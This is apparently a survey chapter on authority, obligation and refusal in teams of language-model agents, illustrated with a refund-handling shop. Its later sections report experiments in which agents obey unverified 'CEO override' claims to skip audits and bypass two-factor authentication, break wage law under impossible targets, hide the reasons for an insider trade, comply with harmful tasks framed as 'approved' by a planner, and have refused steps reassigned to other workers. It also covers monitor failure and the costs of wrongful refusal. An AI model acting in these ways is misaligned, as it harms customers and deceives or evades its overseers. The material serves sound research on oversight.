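The same words can be an order from one agent and a request from another. Dignum and Dignum (2005), in *Task and Social Coordination in Agent Organizations*, give three reasons why an agent might commit to doing what another asks. The first is power, which comes from the structure of the organisation and is largely static. The second is authorisation, which agents can create by agreement, for a certain time and under certain conditions. The third is charity, where the agent has no obligation until it says yes.

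Two of their axioms turn a request into an obligation:

power(*i*, *j*, φ) → auth(*i*, *j*, request(*i*, *j*, φ))

(request(*i*, *j*, φ) ∧ auth(*i*, *j*, request(*i*, *j*, φ))) → O<sub>*ji*</sub> φ

If agent *i* has power over agent *j* with respect to φ, then *i* is authorised to request φ from *j*. An authorised request is an order, and when *i* makes one, *j* has an obligation to *i* to achieve φ.

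A manager agent that has power over a refund agent can order it to issue a refund. The manager has no power over a courier company's agent, which can ignore a request for proof that a kettle left the warehouse intact, or grant it as a favor. But if the manager's company and the courier have agreed that the courier will supply such proof within a day, the same request creates an obligation.

Dignum and Dignum apply their axioms to a scientific conference, where a programme chair needs committee members to review papers. In a hierarchy, the chair's request obliges a member to write the review. In a network, either side can make a binding request. In a market, members apply for the papers they want. The theory has a flaw here, because their description lets the chair decide whether to grant an application, but under the axioms the application itself obliges the chair. In Smith's Contract Net,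 by contrast, a bid binds only the bidder.

Refusing an order also has a different effect from refusing a request. Yamada follows the philosophers John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken, who point out that a person can refuse a request but can only refuse to *obey* a command. The courier's agent has no obligation if it declines a request it has not already agreed to, but the refund agent still has its obligation after declining an order.

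Whether a message is an order depends on the sender's role, not the wording. "Could you refund the kettle?" is an order if the manager sends it, and "You must refund me immediately" is a request if it comes from a customer. But language models are sensitive to wording, so a refund agent might treat the polite order as optional and the rude request as binding. The software can label each message with the sender's role so that the agent doesn't have to infer it from the tone.

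### Writing duties into a specification

Designers need to write authority and duties down in a form that software can read. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) introduced a notation for this called MOISE+. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of advanced AI agents, still cites MOISE+ among the work it builds on.

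A MOISE+ specification has three parts. The structural part lists the roles and the links between them. The functional part breaks each shared goal into smaller goals and groups these into missions that agents can take on. The deontic part defines which missions each role may or must take on, and when.

Hübner and colleagues use a football team as their example. The line link(coach, player, aut) gives the coach authority over the players. An authority link implies a communication link, which in turn implies an acquaintance link, so the coach may also hold information about the players. A designer therefore cannot give the coach authority without also providing a channel for giving the players orders. This meets the first condition for soundness, but MOISE+ does not require anyone to monitor the players.

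Duties come from a separate list. The line obl(middle, *m*<sub>2</sub>, Any) means that a midfielder must take on mission *m*<sub>2</sub> at any time. The mission is to get the ball on the left and pass it to the left attacker. The goalkeeper has permission to take on the mission of scoring, which includes starting the whole plan. Once the goalkeeper does so, the other players must take on their own missions.

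The goalkeeper therefore creates obligations for its teammates without an authority link to them. The coach has authority over every player, but MOISE+ has no rule for what a player must do after the coach gives an order. The delegation rule that Grossi and colleagues propose would fill this gap. In the shop, the specification would need an authority link from the manager to the refund agent, a duty for the refund agent to take on the mission of paying approved refunds, and a rule that the manager's order creates an obligation.

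*Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013) describes a later version of the notation that adds deadlines. In this version, a norm specifies a condition, a role, a mission and a time limit. An agent's role first obliges it to commit to a mission. Once committed, the agent becomes obliged to achieve each goal in the mission when the earlier goals are complete. For example, the refund agent would have no duty to pay until the draft reply had passed review, and would then have, say, one hour to do so.

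The 2005 logic has no deadlines, so a refund can never count as late. In Hübner's system, the software that runs the organisation tracks obligations and can detect a missed deadline. For several kinds of rule, the designer can choose whether the software blocks a violation or obliges an agent to deal with it.

Researchers have begun to use this vocabulary for language-model agents. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) distinguishes a manager that may only comment on a worker's output from one whose directives oblige the worker to revise it. The manager's instructions and the software that relays its messages create this difference, and a worker that ignored a directive would suffer no penalty.

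According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), designers of language-model agents rarely express norms in formal logic and rely on prompts and training instead. An order may then exist only as a sentence in the worker agent's context, where later text can displace it. Designers can combine the two approaches by giving the worker its orders in plain language and using ordinary software to record who owes what, to whom and by when.

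### An obligation is not yet an action

If the refund agent ignores the order, its formal obligation to pay does not help the customer with the cracked kettle. Burgess raises the same objection to imposed authority, and the formal models do little to answer it. Hübner and colleagues say explicitly that they do not cover how agents will, or will not, follow the organisation's norms.

Grossi and colleagues write that a subordinate is obliged to add the delegated goal to its own goals, but their logic has no rule for deriving the goal (G<sub>*b*</sub> φ) from the obligation (O<sub>*b*</sub> φ). They also state a principle of "successful performance", that the organisation should achieve its objectives. The formula for it requires only that each objective be some agent's goal or obligation, so an organisation whose objective is to pay its customers could satisfy it without paying any.

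*A Logic of Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2018) goes further, holding that if a role is in charge of an objective, an agent playing that role will eventually try to achieve it or try to put another role in charge. This guarantees one of these attempts, but not success. Read literally, it would also allow two agents to keep putting each other in charge forever. Dignum and Dignum add that a richer model would only *oblige* the agent to take the initiative, which brings back the original gap.

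Each model thus either leaves unexplained how an order becomes an obligation or simply assumes that it does. That assumption is reasonable for agents whose responses to orders are coded, but not for language models.

Even if the refund agent ignores an obligation, a record of it helps to establish fault. The reviewer can use the record to tell whether the agent failed to pay or the manager never approved the refund.

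### Monitoring the monitors

The control link is meant to deal with such failures, but it only creates another obligation, which the reviewer may ignore just as the refund agent ignored its own. An owner who adds a third agent to monitor the reviewer has the same problem with that agent, and with every monitor added after it. Grossi and colleagues regard this "control of the controllers" problem as unsolvable in human as well as artificial organisations. They concede that the structure can therefore never guarantee success, and say that further levels of control can only bring the organisation closer to its objectives.

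The owner can add levels by assigning a second monitor to the refund agent or a monitor to the reviewer. The second monitor may catch unpaid refunds that the reviewer misses. The reviewer's monitor can detect that the reviewer has stopped checking properly, for example because it looks at one or two payments and reports the rest as correct.

Suppose the refund agent fails to pay 100 of every 1,000 customers it should pay, and each level of monitoring finds and corrects 80% of the remaining failures. One level leaves 20 customers unpaid, two levels leave 4 and three leave about 1. The first level therefore helps 80 customers, the second 16 and the third about 3, though each may cost about the same to run if it has to check every payment.

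The calculation assumes that each level is equally likely to catch whatever the previous one missed. This is doubtful if all the monitors run the same model on similar information, because such agents tend to act alike. Suppose that in 25 of the 100 failures, the shop's payment record wrongly shows that the money went out. Every monitor that relies on the record will miss all 25, however many levels there are.

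The manager and the reviewer could also monitor each other, because the definition of a control link forbids a role only from controlling itself. Neither would be unsupervised, but both would still accept the false record. To find those 25 customers, at least one monitor needs a different source of information, such as the bank's confirmation that the money arrived.

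## Obedience, discretion and refusal

Even when the shop's rules oblige the refund agent to pay a customer, the agent may carry out the manager's order as written, adapt it to facts the manager did not have, or refuse. The oldest theories about these responses come from the study of human companies.

### The zone of indifference

Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order carries authority only if its recipient accepts it. Until then, it is more like a request, according to The Business Professor's *Acceptance Theory of Authority*, a guide for students. Barnard gave four conditions for acceptance. The subordinate must understand the order, believe it fits the organisation's purpose, believe it is compatible with their own interests, and be able to carry it out.

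No company could function if its employees checked every order against these conditions. Barnard explained that employees don't do this because most orders fall within a "zone of indifference", where they accept orders without question. Outside the zone are orders that an employee finds borderline or clearly unacceptable. The more the rewards of the job exceed its burdens, the wider the zone.

For the refund agent, orders to look up a purchase or to pay $60 for a cracked kettle should fall well inside the zone. An order to pay $95 to a customer who sent no photograph might be borderline. An order to email the customer list to a stranger should fall outside.

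Like Burgess's promise theory, Barnard's account is about when orders have any effect, not about when they bind.

Nearly two decades after his book, Barnard came to believe that moral responsibility might guide people in organisations more powerfully than executive authority, according to *Barnard's Regret*. The article proposes replacing self-interested indifference with "ethical acceptance". This concept suits language models better, because a model earns no wage and its developer may have trained it to refuse certain tasks on ethical grounds.

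### Accepting a set of orders

The economist Herbert Simon turned Barnard's idea into mathematics. In a 1988 interview quoted in Wikiwand's *Administrative Behavior*, he said he had derived his ideas of authority and the "zone of acceptance" from Barnard. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) compares sales contracts with employment contracts. In a sales contract, one party promises a specific service at a specific price. In an employment contract, a worker accepts a set of possible tasks for a wage, and the employer picks one later.

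Suppose the kitchenware shop needs a worker for tomorrow. Either complaints will pile up or the stock records will be wrong, with equal probability. The right task for the day is worth 10 to the shop, and the other is worth 2.

- If the parties fix the task today, say answering complaints, the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6.
- If the worker accepts either task and the shop chooses tomorrow, the value is 10 whatever happens.

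Authority is therefore worth 4, all of it from waiting for the facts. If the shop were 90% sure that complaints would pile up, fixing the task would yield 9.2, and authority would add only 0.8.

The result changes if one task is very costly to the worker. Suppose answering complaints costs 1 and correcting the stock records costs 13. An employer that pays a fixed wage has no reason to consider the worker's costs when it chooses tomorrow's task. It will order the stock task whenever the records are wrong, because that task is then worth 8 more to the shop. A worker who foresees this will want a wage that covers the average cost, (1 + 13) ÷ 2 = 7, which leaves 10 − 7 = 3 for the two parties to share. A contract only to answer complaints leaves 6 − 1 = 5, so both can do better if the worker's zone of acceptance excludes the stock task. The two arrangements are equally good when the stock task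 costs 9, because its extra cost then equals its extra value.

The cost of obeying an order usually falls on someone other than the software agent that carries it out. If the shop's manager agent could order the courier company's agent to search hours of warehouse video, the courier company would bear the expense, so it would be sensible to accept only cheaper requests. The shop owner's own refund agent has no wage to bargain over, but some orders, such as one to disclose customers' addresses, could harm customers. A designer can treat that harm as the cost in Simon's model and exclude an order from the zone if the harm exceeds what the shop gains from being able to give the order.

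An employer can widen the range of orders an employee will accept. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) lists three ways Simon thought supervisors influence workers: formal authority backed by the power to hire and fire, loyalty to the organisation, and training. A language model is influenced mainly through training, and the company that trains it is usually not the one that runs the team of agents.

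### When the worker knows more than the manager

In Simon's model, the superior learns the facts before choosing the task. In *Planning to please* (1993), Eithan Ephrati and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied the opposite case, in which the subordinate has some information that the supervisor lacks. Their example is a person on Earth who directs a partly autonomous vehicle on Mars. Because the two also have essentially the same goals, the subordinate is expected to follow the supervisor's true intent as well as it can. They call this "non-absolute control". The subordinate chooses among possible plans by working out how far each one is from the plan the supervisor intended.

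The result depends on how the subordinate measures distance. Suppose the manager agent tells the refund agent to pay $60 to the card the customer used, then send a reply saying that the money is on its way. The refund agent discovers that the bank has closed the card. It has three possible plans:

| Plan | Steps changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the closed card and send the reply | 0 | The customer gets no money and a false message |
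| Pay the new card in the customer's account and send the reply | 1 | The customer gets $60 |
| Send a new kettle and rewrite the reply | 2 | The customer gets something the manager did not approve |

The first plan is closest if the agent counts changed steps, and the second if it compares results. But the first plan would obey the letter of the order and defeat its purpose.

Discretion helps only if the worker judges the situation better than the manager does. In the earlier example, a manager agent with an old report might pick the right task 70% of the time, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. A worker that sees today's complaints might pick correctly 90% of the time, for an expected value of 9.2. If the two success rates were reversed, the worker should follow its orders.

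Discretion is also riskier when the people involved may not share the same goals. If a refund agent gets a new card number from an email rather than from the customer's account, the sender might be a thief. An agent that guesses what its manager would want could then send the money to the wrong person, while asking the manager would take seconds. A vehicle on Mars can wait more than half an hour for an answer from Earth, so there is a better case for letting it decide.

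### How training ranks instructions

A language model takes in the developer's instructions, the user's message and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text returned by tools. They trained a model to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with the higher-ranking ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted.

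This training makes the model likely, but not certain, to respect the ranking.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave, sets out the company's intended ranking of instructions. OpenAI published the first draft in May 2024, according to its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The levels in the February 2025 version, from highest to lowest, were platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, and that when two conflict, the model should put the letter and spirit of the higher one first. For example, no user can override the rule against helping someone build a bomb, but a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them.

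OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

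The revision gives more attention to discretion. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not cover. But the Spec also warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If the user seems unlikely to endorse a request on reflection, the model should check with them. In the case of the closed card, this supports asking about an unfamiliar account rather than paying it on a guess.

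### Where another agent's orders rank

None of the five levels in the 2025 ranking was for a manager agent, so the rank of a manager's order depends on how the surrounding software delivers it. If the order arrives as a user message, the worker's model should give it a user's authority. If it arrives inside a document or a tool's output, the model should treat it as untrusted text, so it may ignore a valid order.

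A manager agent whose orders reach its workers as user messages can have more authority than its owner intended. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec's October revision moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which only the Spec can set, to the user level, where a user can override it. The manager might then tell its workers to stop reporting side effects, although no human had agreed to this.

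The revised Spec also limits managers. According to Mowshowitz, a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly. If the manager agent may not pay more than $100 without approval, it may not have the refund agent do it either.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is more explicit about orders between agents. It names three kinds of "principal" whose instructions Claude models should take into account: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. It defines operators and users by their role in the conversation, so another AI agent can be either. Claude should treat instructions from anyone who is not a principal as information rather than as orders. A manager agent that sets a Claude worker's task is in the position of an operator or user, but the courier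 company's agent and the "Head of Payment Compliance" who wrote to the refund agent are not.

An agent may refuse some orders, even from a principal. Askell and colleagues let Claude decline a task as a conscientious objector, but it should express its disagreement openly, not through deception or sabotage. According to Mowshowitz, the revised Model Spec similarly requires OpenAI's models to flag disagreements and to support correction and shutdown. Under either set of rules, a refund agent may refuse to make a payment, but it may not fake the payment or stop its owner from switching it off.

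Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Only experiments can show how models respond to orders.

### Models under pressure from above

Early experiments on obedience in AI models copied famous studies of people. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and many did. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2023 replication in which GPT-3 and GPT-4, playing participants, also gave escalating shocks when an authority told them to. This result is hard to interpret because the models' training data probably included descriptions of Milgram's experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*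 (2026) warns that some classic effects appear in models only if the prompt names the experiment.

Tests built on office work are more informative. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) gave agents company rules and then a message claiming authority to override them, such as "CEO override". Agents skipped audit logs, bypassed two-factor authentication and exported sensitive data without encryption. Compliance with the rules fell by nearly 49% on average, more than under any other type of pressure tested. Compliance by DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-70B fell to 36% or less. A real chief executive may be entitled to waive a rule, but these agents accepted the claim of authority without proof, as the refund agent accepted its impostor's. The models tested, which also included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old.

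*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 210 workplace tasks, keeping each task the same while changing the supervisor. The supportive supervisor stressed approvals and reversible steps, while the adverse one pressed for immediate progress and asked the agent to act before approval, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. Three AI judges, checked against human labels, then looked for unauthorised disclosure, destructive operations and poor work.

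Agents did at least one of these things in 26.7% of runs with a neutral supervisor, about 15% with a supportive one and about 57% with an adverse one. The effect had the same direction in all six models but varied in size. An adverse supervisor raised GPT-5.2's rate from 30.0% to 74.8% and Tencent HY-3's from 12.9% to 21.4%. Protective messages from fellow agents lowered the average rate under an adverse supervisor by only 5.8 percentage points.

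The supervisor in Workerville is a simulated human user, not a manager agent, so its messages have the rank that models learn to obey. A worker might defer less to a manager agent whose messages rank lower. It is also debatable which instruction should have prevailed, since the same user set the task's safety constraints and then asked the agent to break them.

Pressure sometimes has smaller effects. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), agents had to follow a bank's rules of conduct while dealing with an impatient customer and a note about satisfaction targets. Violations rose only from 8.8% to 9.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents almost never broke explicit rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing information.

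*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) found a much sharper change when agents could not meet a target lawfully. It lowered a labour-cost target in stages to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320 yuan. Seven of eight models went from never breaking the law to breaking it in 90% to 100% of cases within a single stage. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, broke the law in 20% of cases in the second stage and 45% in the third. In a comparison where the target never fell below the legal minimum, every model stayed within the law.

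The bank's customers were only impatient, and the agents could serve them without breaking a rule, whereas the labour-cost target left no lawful way to succeed. This may explain the difference, although the two experiments also used different tasks. An owner who tests a worker only under mild pressure could therefore be reassured, then see it fail suddenly when a manager sets a target that cannot be met lawfully. Watching for a gradual rise in violations would give little warning.

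A reviewer may sometimes be able to catch an agent's violations by reading its explanations. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that agents handling purchases for a company openly justified their violations by weighing costs against benefits. But the paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its manager and then hid its reasons when it reported back.

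### Harmful orders from a planner agent

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tested orders passed from one agent to another. A planner agent received a task and wrote steps for an executor agent. The executor's instructions included the statement that the planner "has validated and approved the following task" and an order to execute each step. The researchers ran each of the 30 harmful tasks three times per condition. These tasks included stealing data, committing fraud and deleting a company's database.

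The researchers also sent the tasks to the executor directly, as a user would. In another version, they disguised each task as routine office work. They used the disguised tasks to compare planner output sent as an ordinary user message with planner output sent with the notice of approval. The table gives the share of runs in which the executor complied.

| Executor | Open request, sent directly | Open request, through an approving planner | Disguised request, planner's output without approval notice | Disguised request, planner's output with approval notice |
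|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 31.1% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | 1.1% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9% | 37.8% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 35.6% | 43.3% | 41.1% | 56.7% |

Gemini was the safest of the four models when the harmful request came directly, but it complied about four times as often when the request came through a planner. Claude complied less often through a planner than when asked directly. A designer who chose a worker using only direct tests would have picked Gemini and missed its higher compliance under a planner.

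The notice of approval made Gemini and DeepSeek more compliant, hardly affected GPT-4o-mini and made Claude less compliant. In a follow-up test, replacing the notice with an instruction to evaluate the task independently sharply reduced compliance. One sentence in a worker's instructions can therefore change which orders it accepts. A designer who tells workers that the manager has already checked everything may remove a safeguard.

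The planner sometimes refused too. With GPT-4o-mini as executor and Claude as planner, the executor complied in 6.3% of runs where the planner refused and 78.6% of runs where the planner produced steps. When given the disguised tasks directly, the executor complied 64.4% of the time. The planner may have let through the tasks that looked most harmless, which would explain part of the gap. Still, the executor could not be relied on to refuse a harmful task once the planner had accepted it.

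The percentages are uncertain. A language model judged whether each answer complied, and its compliance rates were 13 to 28 percentage points higher than those from two other models, though the order of the conditions was the same under all three. The executors were small models without tools, so the experiment measured their willingness to help, not whether they could have done the damage.

### Mistaken orders that look harmless

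A worker can refuse a harmful order only if it recognises the harm. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, studied orders that give no sign of harm. They wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user asks for some work but says that other actions must wait for approval. In one task, the user asks the agents to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but to pay nothing until the user approves. The agents have tools to prepare the batch and to pay it.

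A single agent with the full request took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. When a supervisor agent divided the work among workers, the rate was 2.7%. With three levels of supervisors it was 19.8%, although those teams also had more agents and more handoffs. No agent in these teams was malicious, and no outsider interfered. The supervisors passed on the goal but sometimes weakened or dropped the limit, and the workers carried out what they took to be the next step.

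In the kitchenware shop, this would happen if the manager told the refund agent to "settle" a $150 claim and forgot to mention the owner's approval. Training the agent to refuse harmful orders would not help, because a $150 refund is not harmful in itself. The agent needs to see the owner's original instruction. Xu and colleagues tested software that compared each pending action with the user's first request. The software reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models, but the share of tasks completed fell by 1.6 percentage points.

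### Strict obedience or a right to refuse

The main argument for strict obedience is that it makes a team easier to predict. If every worker does what it is told, an observer can tell what will happen by reading the manager's orders, and the owner can correct a mistake by changing them. If workers use their own judgment, the observer also has to predict that judgment. That could be difficult, since the executors' refusals varied with the model, the wording and a single line about approval.

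A commenter in a discussion of *Claude's new constitution* on the forum LessWrong argues that if a system is supposed only to follow instructions, any failure to cooperate shows that something is wrong. A refusal is harder to interpret when the system has complicated goals of its own, because the system may be working as intended.

The argument against strict obedience is that no worker will stop a bad order, whether the manager made a mistake or an outsider deceived it. The more workers the team has, the more damage one such order can do. The team is also only as predictable as the manager's orders, which are hard to foresee because the manager is itself a language model.

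Whether refusal is worthwhile depends on how often workers refuse wrongly. Suppose the manager gives the refund agent 1,000 payment orders, of which 10 are bad, and each bad one would cost the shop $60. The agent refuses 8 of the bad orders and wrongly refuses 1% of the good ones, which is about 10. The owner spends $5 worth of time on each refusal, so the refusals save $480 and cost about $90. If the agent instead refuses 10% of the good orders, the owner has to handle about 107 refusals, which cost $535, and strict obedience would have been cheaper. If each bad order would cost $5,000, though, those same refusals would save $40,000 and still be worthwhile.

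A designer can keep much of the predictability by writing down the grounds for refusal in advance, as in Smith's Contract Net. The designer could instruct the refund agent to refuse any payment that lacks a required approval or goes to an account the shop has not verified, and otherwise to obey or ask. Any other refusal would still be the kind of warning sign the commenter wants. Unexpected refusals could still occur, because the model's training also affects what it accepts.

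The refusal also has to reach someone who can act on it. In one run reported in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a worker agent refused a risky step, and the manager agent gave the step to another worker, which carried it out. If the refund agent reports its refusals only to the manager, the manager can likewise give a refused payment to any of the other nineteen copies. Each refusal should therefore also go to the owner, and the payment should wait until the owner answers.

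## Rewards and punishments in the manager's hands

The worker agents described so far were not rewarded for obeying or punished for refusing. A manager that can reward and punish them has what French and Raven call reward power and coercive power. For example, the owner of the kitchenware shop could let the manager agent score each copy of the refund agent, send more work to copies with high scores and shut down copies with low ones.

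### The advantage of moving first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower learns it and chooses the response best for itself. The leader therefore picks its strategy by working out how the follower would respond to each option.

Suppose that checking a refund properly lowers the refund agent's score by 2 points because it slows the agent down. The agent loses 10 points if an inspection finds careless work. Each inspection costs the shop $1 and lets it correct any mistake. A careless refund that nobody inspects costs the shop $5.

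If the manager decides each day whether to inspect, neither agent can settle on doing the same thing every time. When the refund agent is always careful, the manager saves money by never inspecting, and then the agent gains by being careless. In the only stable pattern, the manager inspects 20% of refunds and the agent is careless with 20%, which costs the shop an average of $1 per refund. But if the manager can commit in advance to inspecting slightly more than 20%, the agent does best by always being careful, and the shop pays only about 20 cents per refund for inspections.

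*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the general result for two players. A leader that can commit to a strategy, including a random one like this, does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game where both move at once. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.)

The advantage depends on the manager's commitment to keep inspecting, because once the refund agent is always careful, inspections find nothing and the manager has a reason to stop. A learning program can commit itself by freezing its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The shop owner could also have ordinary software, instead of the manager, pick the refunds to inspect.

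### Paying for results

A manager that cannot see how a worker did a job can still pay for the result. Economists study this as a principal-agent problem, in which the manager (the principal) offers a contract and the worker (the agent) decides how hard to work. The contract sets a payment for each possible result, and no payment can be negative.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to the shop. In the shop's version, the manager agent wants the courier company's agent to look for evidence that a kettle left the warehouse intact. Weak evidence is worth 1 to the shop and proof is worth 7.

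| Courier agent's choice | Cost to the courier | Chance of no evidence | Chance of weak evidence | Chance of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick search | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Full search | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

Suppose the shop pays 1 for weak evidence and 3 for proof. A quick search then earns the courier 2 on average, for a profit of 1, while a full search yields a profit of 0.67. So the courier chooses the quick search, and the shop is left with 4 − 2 = 2.

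If the shop stops paying for weak evidence, the courier earns a profit of 0.5 from either search. Economists usually assume that an indifferent worker does what the principal prefers, since a tiny bonus would be enough to decide the choice. The shop therefore gets the full search and keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

This contract works only if the shop knows the odds. A simpler contract pays a fixed share of the result's value. It would leave the shop with at most 3 here, but Dütting and colleagues report that such contracts give the best worst-case guarantee under a broad range of assumptions. The courier's beliefs also matter, and *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies this problem. If the courier's agent wrongly believes that a full search is no more likely to find proof than a quick one, a payment of 3 for proof will not persuade it to search fully.

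*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) notes that a language-model agent paid by the token gains by reasoning at needless length or secretly using a cheaper model. The paper proposes paying the agent a share of the value of its output instead. If the share is below a threshold, τ, the agent does no work. If only one model is available, the principal does best by offering a share equal to the square root of τ. For example, if τ is 4%, the best share is 20%. The agent then reaches 80% of the quality the model is capable of, and the principal keeps 64% of the maximum value. A share of 50% would raise quality to 92% but leave the principal only 46%.

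If the agent can choose between two models, a higher share may lead it to switch from the cheap one to the better one, and the principal may gain by paying that share. In simulations based on the accuracy of real models, learning algorithms acting as principal and agent settled close to these predictions.

### Contracts between learning agents

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents that learn by trial and error make contracts to pay each other. They proved that if the agents have a rich enough choice of contracts and can all see the full state of the game, every equilibrium of a standard type gives the best outcome for the group.

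In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) have a separate principal set the payments by offering a new contract at every step. Their method alternates between finding the agent's best response to the contracts and finding the best contracts given that response, and they prove that it reaches an equilibrium. They tested a version with two agents in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent gains five times as much from a coin of its own colour, so the group does best if each agent leaves the other's coins alone. The group did significantly better with the learned payments than with a simpler hand-written scheme that paid out the same total.

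These agents respond to payments because their designers built them to maximise reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract gives an agent an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can change in response, and that a designer should measure this rather than assume it. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving small sudoku puzzles. Promising the models money for correct answers had no detectable effect. But the models may already have been doing their best, in which case no reward could have improved their work.

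Language models respond to payoffs when their instructions tell them to collect points. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models this goal in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Without any help, the models achieved on average only 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved 80% when they could propose, vote on and accept binding contracts about payments. No player had authority over another, so binding payments can work without a manager. But *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that language-model agents did poorly in asymmetric settings when they bargained over their own contracts.

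### The Hierarchical Game

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave one language-model agent the power to punish and reward the others in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. Their Hierarchical Game extends the public goods game, a standard experiment on cooperation. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and privately decide how many to contribute to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. An agent that contributes *c* tokens therefore ends the round with:

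(20 − *c*) + 1.6 × (total contributions) ÷ 5

Each contributed token returns 0.32 to the giver, so an agent that contributes all 20 loses a net 13.6 tokens. Each agent ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A single free-rider among four full contributors ends with 45.6, while the others end with 25.6.

One agent is the manager. It sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishment and up to another 10 on rewards. Each punishment token takes 3 tokens from the target, and each reward token gives the target 3.

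A punishment must exceed 13.6 to make free-riding unprofitable. Each token takes away 3, so the manager needs five tokens per free-rider, and the budget of ten covers two at once. If all four workers contribute nothing and the manager splits the budget equally among them, each loses only 7.5 and still gains from free-riding.

A manager that could bind itself to a rule would do better. Suppose it announces that it will go down a fixed list and spend five tokens on punishing each of the first two free-riders it finds. The first two workers on the list are certain to be punished if they free-ride, so they contribute. The third worker expects this and sees that it would be among the first two free-riders, so it contributes too, and the fourth reasons the same way. A budget for two punishments can thus deter four workers, provided they believe the threat and follow this reasoning.

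The manager also spends nothing on a threat that works, because there is no need to carry it out. Five reward tokens would make contributing worthwhile for a worker too, but the manager would have to hand them over every time.

### Would the manager carry out the threat?

Punishing a free-rider costs the manager five tokens and earns it nothing in that round. But if the punishment leads the worker to contribute fully in the next round, the manager receives 6.4 tokens from that contribution, which more than covers the cost.

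Punishing an agent in the last round brings no later benefit, so a manager that cares only about its earnings won't do it. If all the agents know this, they will free-ride in the last round whatever happens in the one before. Punishment then has no purpose in the second-to-last round either, and by the same reasoning the threat isn't credible in any earlier round.

Language models may not reason this way. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, told agents running Qwen 2.5 models which round was the last and found no drop in contributions. But Teo also cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end. An owner who doesn't want to rely on the manager to impose penalties could have software deduct them automatically.

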